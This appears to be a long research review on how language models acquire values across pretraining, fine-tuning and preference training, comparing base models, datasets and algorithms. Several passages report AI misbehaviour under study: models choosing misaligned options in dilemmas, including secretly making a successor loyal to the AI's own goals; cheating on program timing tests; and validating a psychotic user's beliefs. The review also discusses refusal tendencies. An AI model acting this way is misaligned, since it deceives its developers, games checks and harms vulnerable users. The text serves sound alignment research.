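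"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Size differences are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between the families, at least for these two words and this question.

### Training reward models on identical data

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the same two small instruction-tuned models. Every run used the same training settings, including two passes through the data, batches of 16, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one pair of reward models on Skywork's roughly 77,000 preferences and the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback, which does not overlap with Skywork. They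 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary.

In the Skywork run, the Llama model again ranked agency words higher and the Gemma model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed through the fourth and then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. Training on the same preferences raised the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". It raised the Llama model's scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its scores for "accuracy" and "decision".

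The gap stayed stable during training, but more data might still have narrowed it. With 77,000 preferences and batches of 16, the first pass ended after about 4,800 steps, so the second half of training only repeated examples. The Unified Feedback runs provide better evidence about the effect of new data. In these runs, the gap shrank as the number of preferences increased, and it took about 100,000 preferences to remove most of it. The choice of preference dataset made little difference.

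The larger datasets also meant longer training, with about 13,000 steps for 106,000 preferences and 1,600 steps for 13,000 preferences. Training on the smallest dataset for 13,000 steps would help to show whether the variety of the data or the length of training was responsible. Repeating each run with several random seeds would also help, because the figure of 100,000 is based on one model from each family for each amount of data. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared with both datasets, but it could easily change the point where the gap seems to close.

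The figure doesn't apply to every pair of base models either. In a smaller extension, the researchers trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. After training on 106,000 preferences, the Qwen model had not converged with the other two. There was also a large gap between two public reward models built on Llama and Gemma, after more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved more of its values too.

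One-word answers are an unusual test for reward models, which mostly learn from full responses. At the end of the Skywork run, the Qwen model's top answer for the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", probably a fragment from software license disclaimers. Comparing the median ranks of many words reduces the influence of such oddities. Similar patterns also appeared in the 2025 paper's search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but those answers were still much shorter than whole paragraphs.

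### Does the difference come from pretraining?

The controlled experiment shows that the starting model matters, but Meta and Google had already tuned the starting models to follow instructions, each using its own examples, guidelines and raters. So b includes an earlier g and r in this experiment. If Google's raters had favored warm answers and Meta's had favored bold ones, the reward models could have inherited that difference even if the pretrained models had been identical.

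Christian and colleagues checked this in the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On positive questions, the pretrained Llama ranked agency words higher and the pretrained Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions. The test statistic for this interaction was 43.2, compared with 58.3 for the instruction-tuned versions.

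This is good evidence that the difference between these two models existed before instruction tuning. It doesn't show how much of the difference between the reward models came from pretraining, because the researchers did not train reward models from the pretrained versions. If they did so with the same preferences and found a similar gap, instruction tuning could not be the cause. The test statistics don't measure each stage's share, because they depend on variation between wordings as well as on the size of the difference.

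Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size, tokenizer and training procedure as well as in pretraining text. The tokenizer also affects the measurement, because it determines which words can be one-token answers. Using only shared tokens makes the comparison fairer, but the alternatives to a token may still differ between vocabularies. The title is therefore reasonable if "pretraining" means everything the developers did before instruction tuning. To attribute the difference to the text, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their pretraining text.

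### Other experiments that swap the base model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, avoided the problem of earlier instruction tuning by starting from pretrained models. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when given its survival rate instead of its mortality rate.

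The researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models with the same instruction data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models with different instruction data. The base model therefore mattered more, but even the groups with a shared base overlapped a lot, scoring only 0.10 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups.

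The design may have understated the effect of the instruction data, because the researchers used LoRA and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. But they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned. The pretrained models again differed in more than their training text. Cognitive biases are also not values, since the way a question is framed may change a model's answer even if the model favors neither freedom nor love.

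Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a question closer to values, which is how chat models balance honesty and kindness. They combined two instruction-tuned bases, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The trained models chose what to say to, for example, someone whose cake deserved one star out of five. From the answers, the researchers used a mathematical model of polite speech to estimate the weight placed on informing the listener, being kind and appearing to balance the two well.

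The Qwen models gave more weight to informing than the Llama models did with both datasets and both algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing, while training on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data led to more weight on kindness. But the differences between the base models persisted throughout training, and Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model may have had the larger effect.

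The comparison is fairer for DPO than for PPO. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the datasets could affect them through the examples and prompts but not through a reward model trained on each dataset's preferences. ArmoRM, one of the ten models Christian and colleagues examined, is also built on Llama 3, so some of Llama's tendencies may have reached the Qwen models through the reward.

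### Whose opinions reward models favor

An audit of seven older reward models seems to give a different result. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used the models to score each possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores to percentages, with each answer's share proportional to e^r, where r is its score, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. In a second comparison, using PRISM participants, the models' agreement with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match.

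The order of the groups was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two reward models' rankings on the survey questions. The models tended to agree most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Reward models can therefore differ greatly in their overall agreement with people and still be closest to many of the same groups. This is compatible with the results on agency and communion, since a base model could change the scores for some answers without changing which groups are closest.

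Both of Elle's results depend partly on how the measure converts reward scores into percentages. If one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, the percentages are 73% and 27%. If another scores them 3 and 0, they are 95% and 5%. The models rank the answers identically, but their agreement with a divided public is very different.

The order of the groups may also be consistent because of how evenly each group's answers are split. A group that splits evenly between two answers can never be more than 50 points away from a model's percentages, while a group that splits 95 to 5 can be 95 points away. Evenly divided groups could therefore rank as close to many reward models, even if those models had unrelated opinions. Unrelated models need not give every group a similar average rank, although Elle expected them to. Shuffling each model's scores among the answers and repeating the analysis would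 show how much of the consistency remains.

The audit can't show what caused the differences between models either. The model with the lowest agreement on PRISM, from Dai and colleagues, and the one with the highest, from OpenAssistant, used different base models and different data. A better test of whether the base model changes whose opinions a reward model favors would be to give the same survey questions to the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical preferences.

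## Measuring one model's values at successive training stages

Christian and colleagues compared different base models after the same training. Another approach is to test a single model's values after each stage of its training. If the model takes sides on immigration after pretraining but avoids doing so after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), something about the SFT stage caused the change. The method needs no new raters, but it needs a saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, from each stage.

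### Stances on 550 questions

In 2025, researchers built the V-PRISM test from PRISM's prompts. It covers 11 topics on which people disagree, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. GPT-4o turned the prompts into plain questions, and the researchers drew 50 for each topic. A model answers in its own words, and GPT-4o classifies each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. For example, answering "yes" when asked whether we should "close the gates and stop immigration" counts as opposing immigration. When Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of the answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time.

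The labels suit some topics better than others. It is clear what opposing the death penalty means, but less clear what it means to oppose "family and relationship values".

The researchers averaged the results into three probabilities for each topic, one for each stance. They then defined two measures of change during a training stage:

- Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance after the stage minus its probability before.
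- Drift time is the share of the stage that had passed when the probability reached its highest or lowest point.

For example, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. On immigration, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, while the probability of support fell by 0.12 and that of opposition by 0.26. Over 50 questions, this drift would mean about 19 more neutral answers, six fewer supporting ones and 13 fewer opposing ones.

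The drift time for all three stances was 0.09, which the researchers describe as very early. But 0.09 is the lowest value they could have observed, because it corresponds to the first checkpoint they saved. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, with 128 examples per step, so the model had already seen about 64,000 examples by the first one.

### Demonstrations as a source of values

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on WildChat and, separately, on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model had written. To estimate the stances in each dataset, they found the examples most similar to the V-PRISM questions and had those labeled too. About 63% of the WildChat examples were neutral, and about 62% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The table gives the average drift toward each dataset's most common stance, calculated from the results for the 11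 topics.

| Pretrained model | Drift toward neutral after WildChat | Drift toward support after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | +0.41 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | +0.41 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +0.34 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | +0.30 | +0.03 |

Training on WildChat made every model more neutral on every topic. Alpaca had a much weaker effect. It raised the larger Qwen model's support on six topics and lowered it on five, and it lowered support for the death penalty in all four models. The researchers suggest that Alpaca, like many synthetic datasets, contains overly agreeable answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that agreed with a user who wanted to stop immigration would oppose immigration.

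The developers of WildChat and Alpaca wanted to help models follow instructions, not to teach them views on abortion. The neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. When the researchers asked the WildChat-trained Llama about abortion, it began by saying that, as an AI language model, it had no personal opinions. OpenAI's guidelines and raters probably shaped that habit in GPT-3.5, and the habit then passed to a model that Meta had pretrained.

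Demonstrations are therefore a fourth source of values alongside the three in v(b, g, r). Writing d for the set of demonstrations, their effect is

v(b, d1) − v(b, d2),

where both models start from the same base and have had no preference training. For neutrality on immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama gives 0.38 − 0.01, or 0.37. This difference is more informative than either drift alone, because the base model's own score cancels out. It still covers everything that differs between the datasets. WildChat has over five times as many training examples as Alpaca, and its prompts came from real users. Having GPT-3.5 and the older model answer the same prompts would show how much of the difference comes from who wrote the answers.

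### Small changes from standard preference data

The researchers next trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. The table shows how the smaller Llama model's neutrality changed, first after training on WildChat and then after training on UltraFeedback.

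| Topic | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The researchers' conclusion that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift" fits the results on abortion, where most of the SFT effect remained. But on climate change, SimPO reversed nearly all of the earlier shift toward neutrality, and PPO reversed about 70% of it.

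The researchers explain the mostly small changes by the value gap, their term for the difference in values between the preferred answer and the rejected one. If both answers on immigration are neutral and raters prefer the clearer one, the model learns to write clearly, but nothing in that preference trains it to change its stance. The researchers measured the gap as the distance between the stance probabilities of the two answers. Two neutral answers have a gap of 0, while a supporting and an opposing answer have a gap of √2, or about 1.41. In both standard datasets, most pairs had a gap close to 0.

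To test this explanation, the researchers collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the standard datasets. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a given value and another opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answer marked as preferred and others with the labels reversed. The two conditions contain the same text, as if two rater pools with opposite opinions had judged the same answers.

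DPO on these pairs greatly changed the models' stances. The smaller Llama model's support for abortion rose by 0.84 when the supporting answers were preferred, and its opposition rose by 0.90 when the labels were reversed. The small drifts with standard data therefore do not reflect an inherent limit of preference training.

The value gap alone may not explain the difference between the datasets, because every synthetic prompt concerned one of the tested topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers a wide range of requests. Training on UltraFeedback might change a model little because few of the dataset's pairs are about immigration, regardless of the value gap within those pairs. The researchers could separate the two explanations by training on the same 9,453 prompts with two neutral answers each, or by mixing the synthetic pairs into UltraFeedback.

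### PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same pairs

The synthetic pairs can also be used to compare algorithms on identical preferences. The table shows how far each algorithm moved the models toward the stance labeled as preferred, again averaged over the 11 topics.

| Starting model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3 billion) after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
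| Llama 3 (3 billion) after WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) after WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 or Qwen3 after Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3 or Qwen3 after Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The last two rows may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix gives the same 198 drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models that started from Alpaca. Two different models would not match to two decimal places throughout, so at least one set must be a mistake.

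If the figures are right for either model, they contradict the conclusion that PPO largely preserves what a model learned in SFT. PPO had almost no effect on the models trained on WildChat, but it moved an Alpaca-trained model 0.36 toward opposition, more than DPO did. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. But they report using the same penalty for every starting point, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference.

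The penalty was also fairly weak, with a weight β of 0.05. If the reward model scored supporting answers 0.25 points higher than neutral ones, ideal training would multiply the odds of support by e^(0.25/β) = e^5, or about 148. The PPO runs on WildChat models probably stopped far short of that. PPO learns only from answers the model writes, and a model that nearly always stays neutral writes few opposing answers to reinforce. But the WildChat models still supported some topics fairly often, and PPO did not increase that support either.

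The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favors and only partly shifts it toward others. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, since DPO moved that model about twice as far toward support as toward opposition. The Llama results do not fit it, since on abortion DPO turned a model that was almost always neutral into one that was almost always opposed.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also differed between the algorithms. Following published recommendations, the researchers used a rate for DPO that was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so DPO's larger effects could come partly from larger steps. Testing several learning rates for each algorithm would be a useful next step. SimPO trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones by a set margin. The researchers suspected that this margin influenced SimPO's results,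 but changing it made little difference.

### What β does in DPO

The paper also says that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point, which is the reverse of the usual reading. To see why, let h measure how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one:

h = ln[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the SFT model. DPO's penalty for the pair is −ln σ(βh), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) as before. To fit a label with 90% confidence, the model needs βh to equal ln 9, or about 2.2. That requires an h of 22 if β is 0.1, but only 4.4 if β is 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the model move farther. The paper gives the usual reading for PPO, where it says that a smaller penalty weight allows more drift, and DPO is derived from the same objective.

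The researchers cite tests with several values of β as confirmation. A small β could produce less drift in a short run because β also multiplies each update, which is proportional to β/2 at the start. The reduced drift would then come from unfinished training rather than a stronger pull toward the SFT model. Optimizers such as Adam rescale their updates and cancel much of this effect, so it may not matter in practice.

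The same formula gives reason to doubt the paper's explanation for DPO's supposed amplification, which is that the training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. Because h compares the model with its own starting point, it is zero for every pair at the beginning of training. DPO therefore initially gives every pair the same weight, whichever answer the SFT model favored.

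### Olmo 3 from pretraining to reinforcement learning

The V-PRISM researchers ran the later training stages themselves on fairly small datasets. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, instead studied checkpoints from a developer's own training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released its training data and a checkpoint from every stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the work in more detail.

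The test has 43,960 queries, each of which forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". A language model rates how strongly each answer favors or opposes each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The value with the higher rating wins, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into a score for every value. The scores are relative, so a value can fall in the ranking because others have risen.

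The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning stage. That stage rewarded only answers that a program could check, which may be why it influenced values so little.

SFT raised values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, and DPO then lowered them. The increase was intended, since the SFT data included examples written for safety, but the decrease was probably accidental. After DPO, for example, the model would validate the beliefs of a user with signs of psychosis.

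### Refusal as a confounder

For many of the 265 values, such as "intellectual property rights", the answer that best expresses the value is often a refusal. A model that only becomes more willing to comply will therefore score lower on many of these values at once, which will look like a broad change of character. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse.

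They discovered this while trying to predict the changes from the DPO data alone. They calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, then measured how well the average difference lined up with each value. The predicted order of the changes correlated with the actual order at 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match. Because refusal accounts for so much of the change, the method may only have detected that the data favored compliance.

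A second version of the test used queries and model answers that avoid refusals. Changes on this version were still related to refusal, though less closely. Refusal is therefore probably part of a broader tendency toward caution, and the 265 scores represent far fewer than 265 independent findings.

V-PRISM has a similar weakness, because its judge labels an answer neutral if it avoids taking a stance. An answer that presents both sides of the abortion debate gets the same label as a refusal to discuss it. Some of WildChat's effect may therefore be a change in willingness to answer.

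Two further experiments with the Olmo SFT model show how much the effect of preference data depends on the starting point. In one, the researchers trained one copy on about 16,000 of the original DPO pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The reversed labels raised the values associated with refusal, and they changed the ranking more than the original labels did. Since both copies were trained on the same texts, it was apparently easier to make this model more cautious than less cautious.

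In the other experiment, the researchers trained the SFT model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and it became less safe. The preferred answers in that dataset are safer than the rejected ones, but a much weaker model wrote them in 2022. The researchers' explanation is that even the preferred answers were far less safe than what Olmo would have written. Raters who consistently chose the safer answer could therefore have helped make the model less safe. The same labels might have had the opposite effect on a starting model that behaved worse than the preferred answers.

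### Gemini without the later stages

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar comparison on much larger models. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT on Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

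The tests covered alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. In another test, the team had the models speed up a program and recorded how often they cheated on the timing. The team also used automated judges to look for various behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly throughout, which surprised the researchers. Google DeepMind does not claim that the result holds for other model families or for future versions of Gemini.

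The comparison shows only that the later stages together made little difference on these tests, which is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, because Google DeepMind's post gives no results for the pretrained models. One reader asked for a comparison with them. If the pretrained models behaved the same way, that would mean SFT also contributed little.

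Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, in which case the result describes one company's training and not reinforcement learning in general. The tests might also miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Yet another reader asked whether "SFT" included training a model to imitate answers it had written under special instructions. If it did, those instructions would be a source of values within the SFT stage.

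Knowing which training stage produced a trait also doesn't identify the examples responsible. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about dates, often fails to remove the trait from the model.

### What a difference between stages identifies

Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be a model's scores after pretraining, SFT and preference training. The stage differences, v₁ − v₀ and v₂ − v₁, add up to the total change, v₂ − v₀, even if the stages influence each other. Each difference is the effect of adding that stage after the stages before it. The harmlessness data suggest that the same stage could have a different effect from another starting point.

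The first difference is also the hardest to interpret, because the pretrained model may not be answering the question in the same sense as the later checkpoints. It continues text, often in the voice of someone on the web. When asked whether schools should teach children about gender identities, the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama generated text that answered yes, discussed how schools could help, and ended by inviting readers to leave comments. After SFT on WildChat, it generated a reply describing itself as an AI model without opinions. Part of the measured drift is this change from a blog post to an assistant's reply. Likewise, Olmo's base model may have ranked low on safety because it continued harmful requests, not because it favored harm.

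Learning to reply as an assistant may take relatively few examples, which could also explain why so much drift appears by the first checkpoint. Researchers could reduce this effect by showing the pretrained model several neutral question-and-answer examples before each test. They could also measure drift from a model given a small amount of SFT on subjects unrelated to values.

The second difference is between two models that both answer questions, but it combines the effects of everything in the preference stage, including the prompts, candidate answers, algorithm, instructions and raters. In UltraFeedback, an AI model scored the answers, so a small drift after training on that dataset is weak evidence of how much a human rater pool would have changed the model's values.

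No analysis of checkpoints can separate the effects of raters from the effects of their instructions. Suppose one pool of raters opposes immigration and labels by its own opinions, while a second pool with mixed views follows a guideline to prefer answers that oppose immigration. If both pools prefer the same answers, the two training sets are identical and the resulting models differ only by chance. Researchers therefore have to vary the raters and the instructions during labeling, then train from the same checkpoint on each set of labels.

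## Changing the pretraining text and repeating the later training

Swapping one base model for another changes more than the pretraining text. To isolate the text, researchers can train models on corpora that differ only in a chosen part, give every model the same later training, and test them before and after it. If t1 and t2 are two versions of the corpus, and v₀ and v₂ are again the scores after pretraining and after preference training, the effect of the text is

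- before the later training: v₀(t1) − v₀(t2)
- after the later training: v₂(t1) − v₂(t2)

Dividing the second difference by the first gives the share of the effect that survived. Testing a single model after each training stage can't give this share, because there is no model pretrained on a different corpus to compare it with.

### Writing about AI in the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues used this design to test whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. If the web is full of stories about machines that deceive their makers, a model told that it is an AI might deceive its makers too. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

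They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage of base-model training that adds higher-quality text. There were four main versions of the corpus:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text.
- **Filtered:** the same text after a blocklist had removed most writing about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining documents.
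- **Misaligned documents:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and takes the harmful option.
- **Aligned documents:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which the AI takes the good option.

The test has 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios, and they generated none for the other 1,503. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs.

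The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the questions with matching documents. The models in the last two rows were trained on synthetic documents only in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training, and on about a tenth as much of this text.

| Corpus | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
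| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |

The aligned documents also reduced the rate on the 1,503 questions without matching documents, from 39.6% to 5.9% before post-training, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The misaligned documents, when spread throughout training, made no difference on these questions.

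### How much of the difference survived

Before post-training, the aligned-documents model chose the misaligned option 35.5 points less often than the unfiltered model. Every prompt in that test told the model that it was an AI. After post-training, the gap was 28.6 points (about 81% of the original) with the closest equivalent to those prompts, and 21.7 points (about 61%) without a system prompt.

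This comparison changes both the amount of text about AI dilemmas, which the aligned documents greatly increase, and the message about how AI behaves. Comparing the aligned and misaligned documents instead keeps the subject and the amount of text nearly constant. The gap between those two shrank from 41.6 points to 13.7 without a system prompt, leaving about a third of it. For documents added at the end, the gap shrank from 72.6 points to 30.5, leaving 42%.

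Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model did, while the model trained on a tenth as many, only at the end, chose it more often. Tice and colleagues point to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which added varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan to a fixed amount of clean web text when training a 1-billion-parameter model. They take this paper to suggest that early exposure to bad behavior can make the behavior easier to remove in later training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the model was still training on misaligned documents. The researchers can't explain that drop.

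Chance is one possible explanation, since they trained only one model per condition. The paper's standard errors reflect variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could much more easily explain the 4-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models after post-training.

Better post-training might also achieve what the aligned documents did. The finished OLMo 3 7B, a model of similar size whose developers created the post-training data used here, chose the misaligned option on 15.2% of the same questions. However, Tice and colleagues report in their forum post on *Alignment Pretraining* that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back toward their rates before post-training. The pretraining text could therefore matter more than the table suggests to someone who fine-tunes a finished model.

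### Later tests with larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with the same synthetic documents. OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same reasoning training and no safety training.

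On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misbehavior may help a model whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly, because the stories make the subject more prominent. That would also fit the low misalignment rate of Tice and colleagues' model that was trained on misaligned documents throughout. But OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, so its experiment doesn't test what happens when they are present from the start.

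In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how later training affects what models retain from earlier text. They invented a setting where an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the others chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Only the earlier text could have caused this difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that identical fine-tuning could produce different values depending on which documents a model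 had read first.

The effect was fragile, however. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored the opposite principle, the two rates fell to 13% and 46%. The charter model could still describe and endorse the charter in conversation. In an experiment with another model, training on text about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points when measured after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. These figures come from an invented task, and most conditions had a single training run.

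In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents favorable to animals and another on questions and answers with a similar message. On a test of compassion toward animals, the first scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Both copies had learned from material about animals, so the closing of the gap shows that documents lost their advantage over questions and answers, not that unrelated training erased the value itself. A better control was a model that read documents about urban density, which scored 44.8%, compared with 55.7% for one that read about animals.

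### Partisan text at the end of training

An older experiment used real articles and posts instead of synthetic ones. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They scored the models' responses to 62 political statements on social and economic scales from −10 to 10.

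The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were small. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news.

The researchers then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on identical data, making them classifiers for hate speech and misinformation rather than chat models. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly changed, but the versions made somewhat different errors. The one trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting hate speech against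 dominant groups such as men and White people. However, the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four on hate speech against men. The researchers did not repeat the political test after fine-tuning, so nobody can calculate how much of the original shift survived.

Continued pretraining changes only the last text a model is trained on. Tice and colleagues found that, before post-training, synthetic documents added at the end had a larger effect than ten times as much text spread throughout. A partisan collection might therefore move a model much less if developers mixed the same articles into its corpus from the beginning. But Feng and colleagues left the original corpus in place, so their experiment can't show how a model would respond if its whole corpus leaned one way.

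### Political leanings in existing corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of existing training data without changing it. They sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining datasets had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.3 in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and 4.5 in its preference data, although a smaller share of the documents in those two datasets was political.

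The researchers also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They calculated a dataset's stance on a policy as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting it and O the number opposing it. They measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting guides, with 2,160 answers per statement. The correlation between a model's eight stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main pretraining dataset, and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not significant.

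The correlation was therefore already present in most of the base models, before any rater or fine-tuning example could have produced it. But it can't show that the text caused the stances, and Ceron and colleagues say so. One difficulty is that the pretraining datasets have nearly the same leanings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second one, the model's correlation with the second must be at least

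0.92 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.77.

A model would therefore appear to match a corpus it had never seen. The 0.92 is also based on only eight issues, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.62 to 0.99.

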